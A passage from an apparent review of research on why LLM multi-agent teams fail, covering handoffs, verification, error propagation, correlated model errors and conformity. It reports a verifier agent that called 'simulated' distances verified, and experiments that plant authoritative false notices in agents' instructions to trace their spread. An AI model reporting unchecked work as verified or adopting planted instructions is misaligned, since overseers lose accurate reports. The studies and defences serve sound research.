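The 12% probably underestimates how many failures start between agents, because runs are labelled by their visible symptom, which a bad handoff may have caused. Wang and colleagues had Claude reread 95 failed runs, mostly from Magentic-One and from AG2 teams in which a manager agent assembles a group of experts. In nine of the 15 runs labelled as task derailment, the failure began when the manager gave its group a garbled version of the task or a different task. Eight of the 44 runs labelled as incorrect verification began the same way, so the agents approved an answer to the wrong question. No human annotators checked the results, and the traces came from older systems.

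Agents can also fail to share information when both understand the task. In one of the Berkeley examples, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent has access to documentation showing that the username must be a phone number, but doesn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor never asks what is wrong and keeps supplying the wrong username until the attempt fails. The Berkeley researchers argue that standard message formats would not prevent this, since the two agents could already read each other's messages. The phone agent failed to recognise what the supervisor needed to know.

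*ToMAS* (2026) used failures of this kind to build a small test of whether a model can work out what its partner knows. It started from traces in the Berkeley dataset with at least one inter-agent failure, including 217 from MetaGPT, and produced 39 usable questions. Strict selection may partly explain why so few questions resulted, but the low number also fits the observation that many failures in this category have little to do with what a partner knows.

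Developers receive conflicting advice about how much information agents should pass on. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes one practitioner who blames contradictory results on subagents that cannot see one another's work, and who recommends sharing full traces. In common designs, subagents instead return condensed summaries to the lead agent. Full traces would have given the supervisor a chance to find the username rule, but they also make every agent read much more, including any mistakes by other agents.

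### Checks that miss the whole task

A team can have a verifier and still fail to check the result that matters. ChatDev's reviewing agents checked whether the code for a chess program would compile, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess, so a faulty game passed every review. The Berkeley researchers therefore recommend testing the finished result against the original objective as well as checking the code.

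The same gap appears outside programming. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability, though no later agent checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another team, agents that criticised one another's forecasts persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view.

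The trace often contains evidence contradicting the error before the run fails. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 68 of the 95 failed runs, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

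In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the team was repeating itself without making progress, then wrote a new plan based on the same false belief. A useful verifier would therefore have to read the evidence directly, and the team would have to correct its beliefs as well as its next step.

### Better roles and better verification

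The Berkeley researchers tested whether redesigning an agent team reduces failures when the model stays the same. In ChatDev, which ran on GPT-4o, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive agent before they had settled the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the higher-ranking agent could end a conversation. The share of programming tasks completed correctly rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

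A second version let the agents return to earlier stages, which ChatDev normally passes through only once. Work ended when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review comment, or when they reached a maximum number of rounds. This version completed 13 of the 32 tasks (40.6%), compared with 8 (25%) for the original and 11 for the first revised version. With so few tasks, chance could account for some of the improvement. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, the redesigned workflow raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

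The researchers also changed an AG2 team that solves school-level maths problems. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy almost as much with GPT-4o, from 84.3% to 88.8%, but made no clear difference with GPT-4. How much a design change helps may therefore depend on the model.

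The Berkeley researchers conclude that better models alone will not be enough. They draw on research into human organisations, including Perrow's work on accidents, to argue that a group of capable members can still fail badly when its structure is flawed. The experiments support the weaker claim that design matters, because results improved without a better model. They do not show how far a better model would have raised the original team's success rate. The redesigned ChatDev still failed most of its programming tasks, so the experiments also do not show that redesign alone would be enough.

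### The same failures in newer models

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. It tested the framework with a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro on a high setting. With the stronger model, the success rate rose from 18% to 62% on software repairs, from 21% to 51% on tasks in a computer terminal and from 73% to 98% on customer service. These gains are much larger than those from redesigning ChatDev, although the tasks differ. On this evidence, the Berkeley conclusion understates how much a stronger model can help an unchanged team.

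The design of the team still affected the results. When the cheap model could consult the stronger one at moments chosen by a trained controller, it completed 48% of the software repairs at about half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. Verification failures remained common in failed runs, and adding an adviser made another failure mode on the Berkeley list possible, because the cheap model could ignore the advice.

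IBM and members of the Berkeley team looked for the same failures in IT operations. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 traces of an agent that investigates outages in simulated business systems. The agent worked alone, so the results show which failures persist in newer models but don't cover handoffs between agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent found 75.5% of the correct causes on average, and its failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the three models, it found 12.4%, and its failed runs averaged 5.3.

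Unlike a simple count of failures, this study also compared failed runs with successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports the figures for incorrect verification:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap is large for all three models, and Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. But part of the association follows from the definition, because an agent that reports a wrong cause as confirmed has almost necessarily verified it incorrectly. The agent also recovered from many bad checks, which may explain why the article lists incorrect verification among both fatal and recoverable failures.

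Step repetition, the most frequent failure mode in the Berkeley data, is a poor indicator of failure. It appeared in 71% of Gemini's failed runs and 59% of its successful ones, and in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent may have good reason to query the same measurement twice, for example to check whether a repair worked. A mode's share of recorded failures is therefore a poor guide to which mode an operator should fix first.

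### Right answers from teams that do not cooperate

Successful runs can also hide failures of teamwork. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) took teams whose roles and links an algorithm had chosen for one subject, such as law, and gave them questions from another. A language model labelled 100 traces with the Berkeley modes, and about 59% of the failures involved roles or the flow of information between agents. In one run, an agent assigned to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation.

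The final answers were still often correct. Teams designed for legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% for teams designed for science. But on the science questions, a measure of how closely and distinctively the legal teams' agents kept to their roles fell to 22% of its value on legal questions. So and colleagues attribute such results to the strength of the individual models, which can often solve the problem alone.

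In a further test they replaced either a team's links or its roles with ones designed for other subjects. Replacing the links lowered accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points and raised it by 2.8 in one subject, while replacing the roles lowered it by 8.6 to 18.6 points. This agrees with the Berkeley finding that role descriptions matter, and it suggests that messages between agents may add little on questions one model can answer alone.

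The Berkeley study reports that agent teams often improve only slightly on existing benchmark results, but its classification of failures does not compare teams with single agents. A trace in which agents misunderstood each other does not show that a single agent would have succeeded, because the task may have been too hard for that model in any arrangement. To find out, researchers have to give the same task to a team and to a single agent.

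### Failures outside the benchmarks

The teams in the Berkeley study failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Because each framework worked on a different benchmark, these rates can't be used to rank them. Failure rates in business use may also differ. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are hard, whereas a company would normally choose work that its agents can do and could add human review. But ordinary work also has difficulties that benchmarks leave out, such as tasks without clear answers and environments that nobody controls.

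The closest evidence on systems that developers build and maintain comes from bug reports. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from 229 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. The collection ends in mid-2025 and includes failures of agents that work alone. Failures clustered at the stage where agents carry out actions, and often involved tools, connections to other software or the underlying infrastructure. For example, an agent might send a valid request to an outside service that has changed its format.

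Li and colleagues mapped the types of GitHub failure to the 14 Berkeley modes and found that 63% of the failures belong to types with no counterpart. When they examined 50 cases individually, they judged that 39 did not fit any mode. The difference may arise partly because developers report the crashes and broken connections they notice, while researchers reading a conversation are better placed to notice misunderstandings. An operator who looked only for the Berkeley modes would miss many faults that stop real systems from working.

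The mix of failures also varies between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) compares three systems with different purposes. Poor division of the task caused 34% of failures in one and none in the other two. In the system that diagnoses computer faults, 95% of failures came from missing a critical record or querying measurements wrongly, and neither happened in the other systems. Some of the Berkeley failure modes cannot occur between agents that keep separate private histories, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026).

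The Berkeley team has since moved towards making a separate list of failure types for each system. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models derive these types from a system's own traces. Across six subject areas, the lists for any two shared on average only 14% of their combined types. Some of the new types, such as a physics derivation that is numerically consistent but violates a physical law, require knowledge of the subject to recognise.

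They also gave failure lists to working agents as feedback. A coding agent that reviewed its work in free text solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems. It solved 68% with the general Berkeley list and 70% with a list derived from its own traces, a difference of about one problem between the two lists.

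## Experiments on whether errors grow or shrink as agents pass them on

Some researchers study how teamwork affects errors by giving the same tasks to teams and to single agents. Others plant an error in a team, or follow one that arose naturally, and record what each agent does with it. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment a false statement reached every agent, while in another a measure of unsupported content fell by about a third as agents revised one another's work. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things and the agents differed in what they could check.

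### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the largest comparison, in the study that also measured how much extra work each topology needs. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, which covered financial analysis, web research, office tasks, software repair, work in a computer terminal, and planning in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Most teams had three workers.

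Every configuration had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (roughly 3,600 words) per attempt. Messages between agents counted toward this budget, so a team had fewer tokens left for the task than a single agent did.

Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was a loss of 0.3%. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded in 34.9% of tasks and a team with an orchestrator in 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The largest loss was on planning, where a single agent succeeded in 56.8% of tasks and a team of independent workers in 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%.

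The structure of the tasks explains much of the contrast. A financial question is easy to divide. One agent can read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. In the planning benchmark, an agent has to craft an object from materials it already holds, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the object. One team split this work among three agents, although only the crafting needed an agent. The first researched the recipe, the second checked an inventory already visible to all of them, and the third crafted the object. Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so complexity alone cannot explain the difference.

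The other benchmarks show smaller effects. On software repair, the single agent succeeded 52.2% of the time, and every kind of team did slightly worse, at 44.4% to 51.1%. The study's best-supported statistical finding is that teams gain less where a single agent already does well, with the benefit fading once the single agent's success rate reaches about 45%. That threshold is only a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a team of peers did better, at 66.4%. On terminal tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the rate to 27.8%. The software and terminal results also rest on 20 tasks each, so each configuration's success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

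The fixed computing budget makes the comparison fair, but it limits how far the results apply to teams with larger budgets. The number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts about seven turns for a single agent, 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, this leaves each agent in a large team with little computing for its own reasoning. A company that lets a team use several times as much computing as one agent might see smaller losses, but it would pay more.

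### The 17-fold amplification figure

The study is widely known for a different result, that independent workers amplified errors 17.2-fold while an orchestrator held the amplification to 4.4-fold. Kim and colleagues reported these figures in their January 2026 announcement, where they described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

The paper defines the figure differently. It is a trace-level estimate of how much extra computing work arises from failures of coordination. For the effect on results, Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level measure, which divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The two extreme cases give

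Finance with an orchestrator: (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57

Planning with independent workers: (1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92

The finance team failed 43% less often than a single agent, and the planning team failed almost twice as often. Single agents failed in 53.4% of tasks overall, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often, which rules out a 17-fold increase in failed tasks.

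The paper puts the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates it reports imply a slightly lower range, from 0.98 to 1.18:

| Design | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
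| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The two measures rank the teams differently. Decentralised teams failed least often, although their trace-level amplification was the second highest. The trace-level figure for independent workers is also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. These workers exchanged no messages, had no recorded coordination failures and needed less extra work than any other kind of team. Their rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher than a single agent's. In the three designs where agents could check one another, the rate was 22.7% lower on average.

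The 17.2 figure also comes from a design that excluded cross-checking to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so it doesn't describe a system in which a company has three agents answer separately and then compares their answers.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which properties of a system predicted its success. Trace-level amplification was not a significant predictor on its own (*p* = 0.658, where the conventional threshold is below 0.05). It did interact with task difficulty (*p* = 0.022), and higher amplification tended to go with lower success on tasks where a single agent already did well. But the researchers assigned each topology one amplification value and used it for every benchmark, so the regression can barely separate the effect of amplification from the effects of the topology's other features. They conclude that efficiency and extra work explain the differences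 between designs better than the spread of errors does.

A regression that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation across configurations not used to fit it. Adding 16 more terms, including all the coordination measures, raised this to only 37.3%.

On web research, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator. For all three companies, the team did two to five percentage points better with the strong model among the workers. This casts some doubt on the idea that an orchestrator helps mainly by catching errors, because a team should then benefit most from having its strongest model in that role. The results suggest that good checking cannot make up for poor work, though the differences are small for a benchmark of 100 tasks.

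### A planted error in six frameworks

Success rates don't measure how far a particular mistake spreads. Xie and colleagues, whose model of spreading errors compares adoption with correction, measured this by planting a mistake in agent teams built with six common frameworks. They gave the agent that starts the work a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that explicitly rejected it.

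In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, but the error still spread. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In teams with an orchestrator, it spread to the workers once the orchestrator accepted it, and in groups that shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three steps.

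How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks with an orchestrator, an error that began with the orchestrator reached the whole team. When the error began with a worker, the average infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, so an orchestrator can contain a worker's mistake.

These results describe an error that agents had little chance of detecting. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow, and the other agents received it from another agent they had no obvious reason to doubt. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it seldom affected the final result, except in MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. False claims presented as credible affected the result far more often. The finding that errors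 spread to every agent is therefore strongest for errors that seem authoritative.

The same caution applies to the correction rates in Xie and colleagues' model, which were at most 2.5% per round. These rates come from a calibration experiment in which five agents passed on a random codeword. A codeword is neither true nor false, so no agent had a reason to correct it. When the researchers fitted the model to runs with false claims, they again found correction rates of 2% or less, but most of those claims were designed to be believed. Agents may well correct ordinary mistakes more often.

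### Revision in a chain

Other researchers have tracked the errors that models make on their own. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The experiment included 500 chains and 1,250 answers.

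The researchers split each answer into factual claims, compared each claim with a set of reference facts, and had a language model judge it as well. They combined the results into a "hallucination score" between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more unsupported content. By this measure, the errors shrank as agents passed them on. In chains of three agents, the last agent's average score was 0.272, about 64% of the first agent's 0.422. In chains of two, the average fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

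Some correct content disappeared along with the errors. Factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents, and the score for the quality of the answer fell by an average of 0.017 at each handoff. The fate of individual claims helps to explain this:

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected an error | 35.2% |
| The agent kept an error | 21.3% |
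| The agent weakened an error | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The agent made an error worse | 7.3% |
| The agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The agent changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

More than half of the claims were errors that agents had corrected or weakened, which is evidence of repair. But an agent can also lower the score by deleting a doubtful claim, which leaves the reader with a safer but less informative answer.

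The order of the models may explain another part of the fall in scores. In the main experiment, the average scores by model exactly match the average scores by position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The last score may therefore be low partly because Llama's answers tend to score low.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when Llama wrote last, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3's first drafts had averaged 0.418, so it made fewer unsupported claims when it had two earlier answers to work from. Its score fell by 0.08 to 0.09, a little over half of the 0.15 fall in the main experiment, which suggests that revision helps, but by less than the main experiment implied.

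Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 were more accurate than those that ended with Llama (about 0.79 compared with 0.77), but they had higher hallucination scores. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain but also had a higher hallucination score.

### Why the results disagree

These findings can all be right about the same team because the experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues' 17.2 is an estimate of extra work, Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted one statement, and Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. Suppose the insurer's intake agent makes four mistakes in a claim file. Later agents correct three misspelt names and addresses, but they all accept the amount with the misplaced decimal point. The number of errors has fallen by three quarters, even though the most expensive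 one has spread to every agent.

Some types of error are also easier to see than others. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their traces into types and compared teams with single agents. The rate of contradictions was 9.1% in teams with an orchestrator, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. The gap was larger for omissions of earlier information (8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2%) and smaller for numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units (18.3%, compared with 20.9% to 24.1%). In hybrid teams, the rate of numerical errors was higher than for single agents, at 26.4%, as rounding errors passed from agent to agent. A reviewer can spot a contradiction by reading the text, but a wrong number usually looks like any other number. The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment was hard to spot for the same reason, since nothing in its wording showed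 that it was out of date.

Whether an error grows or shrinks may depend most on what the receiving agents can check it against. An agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains could recognise a false claim about photosynthesis because models learn a good deal about the subject in training. It also had the original question. An agent told that a data source has changed has no such knowledge, so it has to trust the message or look for outside evidence.

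Yu and colleagues tested this more directly in their teams of Qwen models, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They introduced a factual error into either one agent's input or the material that all the agents received. The team's accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent did. In a team where all the agents exchanged messages, the oldest model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

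Part of this gap arises because the error entered at several points instead of one. But the gap also fits the idea that a team can absorb one member's mistake as long as the others hold correct evidence. When the shared source is wrong, agents that agree with one another are only repeating its error. For the insurer, an error in the claim file is therefore more dangerous than an error in a single message. A payment agent that reads the invoice directly would have separate evidence, even if it ran on the same model as the others.

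The age and size of the models also matter, though less predictably. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every kind of team when no error was planted, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all its agents received the false information. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes of its own without being better protected against a false source.

Kim and colleagues repeated the web-research benchmark with three models newer than those in their main comparison. Independent workers did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% compared with 45%), as the earlier results would suggest, but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% compared with 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% compared with 34%). The regression had correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back from the original data, but for all three newer models it wrongly predicted that the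 hybrid design would perform best. A ranking of topologies from one generation of models is therefore a weak basis for choosing a design for the next.

### Predicting spread from each agent's response

If errors behave so differently from one system to another, an operator needs a way to estimate whether they will grow or shrink in a particular team. Yu and colleagues designed Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA) for this purpose. It predicts a team's response from the responses of its agents.

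The method first has the team of agents answer the same question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model then compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the difference on a scale from 0 to 1 in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task. Each comparison produces a list of four scores, *x*.

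From many such pairs, the researchers estimate two tables of coefficients for each agent:

*x*ᵢₙ = *A* × *f*

*x*ₒᵤₜ = *M* × *x*ᵢₙ

Here *f* lists the differences in everything that reaches the agent, from the original material and from other agents. The table *A* describes how these differences combine in the agent's input, and *M* describes how much of the difference in the input appears in the output.

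To make a prediction, the researchers measure only the difference at the point where the error enters. They apply the first agent's two tables, pass the predicted output to the next agent, and continue along the links to the final answer. If agents exchange messages in several rounds, each turn counts as a separate step.

A simplified example uses one number instead of four. Suppose an error changes a planner's input by 1.0 and its output by 0.5. Two workers receive the plan, and each passes on 60% of the change, or 0.3. A final agent gives each worker's output a weight of 0.4, so its input changes by 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. If it passes on 90% of that, the answer changes by about 0.22. An operator could see from this that making the planner half as responsive would halve the effect on the answer, while doing the same to one worker would reduce it by only a quarter.

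The model's coefficients cannot be negative, so errors that arrive by two routes can add up but never cancel. The model can therefore represent one worker correcting another only indirectly, through smaller weights.

REPA's predictions tended to rank the observed effects in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.47 for the best simpler model. Its advantage in predicting the size of the change was much smaller, with an average error of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the simpler model. The method is therefore better at identifying which team is most sensitive to an error than at estimating how much damage the error will do.

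Its accuracy also varied by subject, with correlations ranging from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. To check the model that scored the differences, the researchers compared its scores with those of two stronger models. Agreement was good on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) and weaker on invented content (0.60). But the main predictions relied on an earlier scoring procedure, which this check did not cover.

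The method did help to choose where to intervene. The researchers disabled selected agents, which lowered the teams' accuracy to about 17%, and then restored the original instructions of only one agent. When REPA chose that agent, accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the undamaged teams' 32%.

In another test, one chosen agent received documents retrieved for the question. Teams with this setup were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than teams without documents, and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as giving them to one. Compared with giving them to one agent, this was clearly more accurate with the oldest model, only two points more accurate with the smallest, and four points less accurate with the largest. Operators may therefore not need to give every agent its own evidence, as long as the right agent receives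 it.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues instead placed a checking module between the agents. It intercepts every message before delivery, so developers can add it without changing the agents' roles or links. Early interception limits how much work builds on an error. When the researchers intervened at the second step of a workflow, an average of one round of work contained the error, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth step.

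The module splits a message into separate claims and compares each one with a record of the claims it has already confirmed, their sources and the links between them. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the module returns the message with the conflicting evidence and tells the sender to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, the module deletes the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

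Most new information neither follows from the record nor contradicts it. The operator chooses one of three settings for handling these uncertain claims. The fastest setting forwards them with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced setting verifies claims from influential agents, such as orchestrators and those that write summaries, and forwards the rest with a warning. The strict setting verifies every uncertain claim by searching for outside evidence and having a language model judge it.

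The researchers planted false messages in three frameworks and compared the module with three alternatives. The table shows how often the final result was free of the planted error, how often it was also usable, and the cost per usable result.

| Defence | Free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
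| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard that restricts who can pass control to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

An operator should not judge a defence only by how many errors it prevents. The last two defences kept the error out of most final results, but usually by disrupting the work so much that the team produced nothing usable. Removing a single claim, by contrast, leaves the rest of the message intact. The strict setting prevented only slightly more errors than the balanced one but used nearly twice as many tokens.

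The often-quoted rate of "at least 89%" is an average for the fastest setting. Performance was worst in LangGraph, where that setting kept the error out of 58.3% of results for one type of false message. For another type, the rate was 76.7% at all three settings, so stricter checking did not help.

The researchers also removed parts of the module one at a time. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40% of results were free of the error. When the module still identified false claims but no longer blocked them or sent them back, only 3.1% were free of it, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence, so detecting errors without stopping them made almost no difference in these teams. That version also used more tokens than any other in the test.

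The module needs a reliable source to check claims against. In these tests, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, which gave the agents outside evidence they otherwise lacked. An insurer could use invoices and policy documents in the same way, but many of the judgements that agents pass on, such as whether the cause of a leak is unclear, have no record to settle them. A false claim can also enter the confirmed record, and the module will then treat correct claims that contradict it as errors and send them back.

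## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistake

A second agent can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Suppose two agents answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a person investigates every disagreement. If *p* is the error rate of each agent and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of the first agent's errors that the second exposes = (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)

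If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the second exposes 90% of the first one's mistakes, and both agree on a wrong answer in only 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the second agent exposes only 27% of those mistakes, and the share of cases where both agree on a wrong answer rises to 7.3%. The second agent costs the same either way, so its value depends on how closely the errors of real models match.

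### Agreement on wrong answers across more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that compared topologies) reports the largest measurement. The researchers took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking of models run by Stanford University, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a similar ranking by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

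On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would probably attract unrelated people too. But shared errors are a problem for an operator who relies on agreement between models, whether they come from the models' similarity or from tempting wrong options.

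After controlling for other differences, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A second model is therefore less likely to catch the mistakes that more accurate models still make.

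Models from different vendors can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the suspect questions.

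Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even though they shared no particular misconception. Spiro's figures therefore can't be converted directly into a number of independent opinions. However, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, so they shared at least one bias.

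Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used a measure without this problem, recording only whether each agent was right or wrong. They set up a simulated market in which ten agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.70. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of independent agents gives

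*N*eff = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3 ≈ 1.4

Larger markets were no more accurate. Markets of 5 to 40 agents chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent.

The agents could see the market price, so they might have been following one another. But when Begin and colleagues had agents from four model families answer alone, copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68. Most of the similarity therefore came from the models themselves. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the correlation may be higher than in ordinary work.

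Some of the similarity arises late in training, when developers adjust a model to favour answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tülu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so training that improves each agent can also make a group of them less diverse.

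Operators can make the agents somewhat more diverse without changing the model. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. At that level, the ten agents were equivalent to about two independent forecasters. Increasing the randomness of the answers also lowered the correlation, but accuracy fell to 62% at the highest setting.

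### Abandoning a right answer

Isolating agents from one another prevents conformity, in which an agent abandons a correct answer because others disagree, but it doesn't remove the errors that come from shared training.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured conformity in 23 open models. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again and said that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that answer on three tests.

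| What the model was told | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other model gives the wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority gives it, but one model gives the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four models all give it | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four give it and say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four give it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

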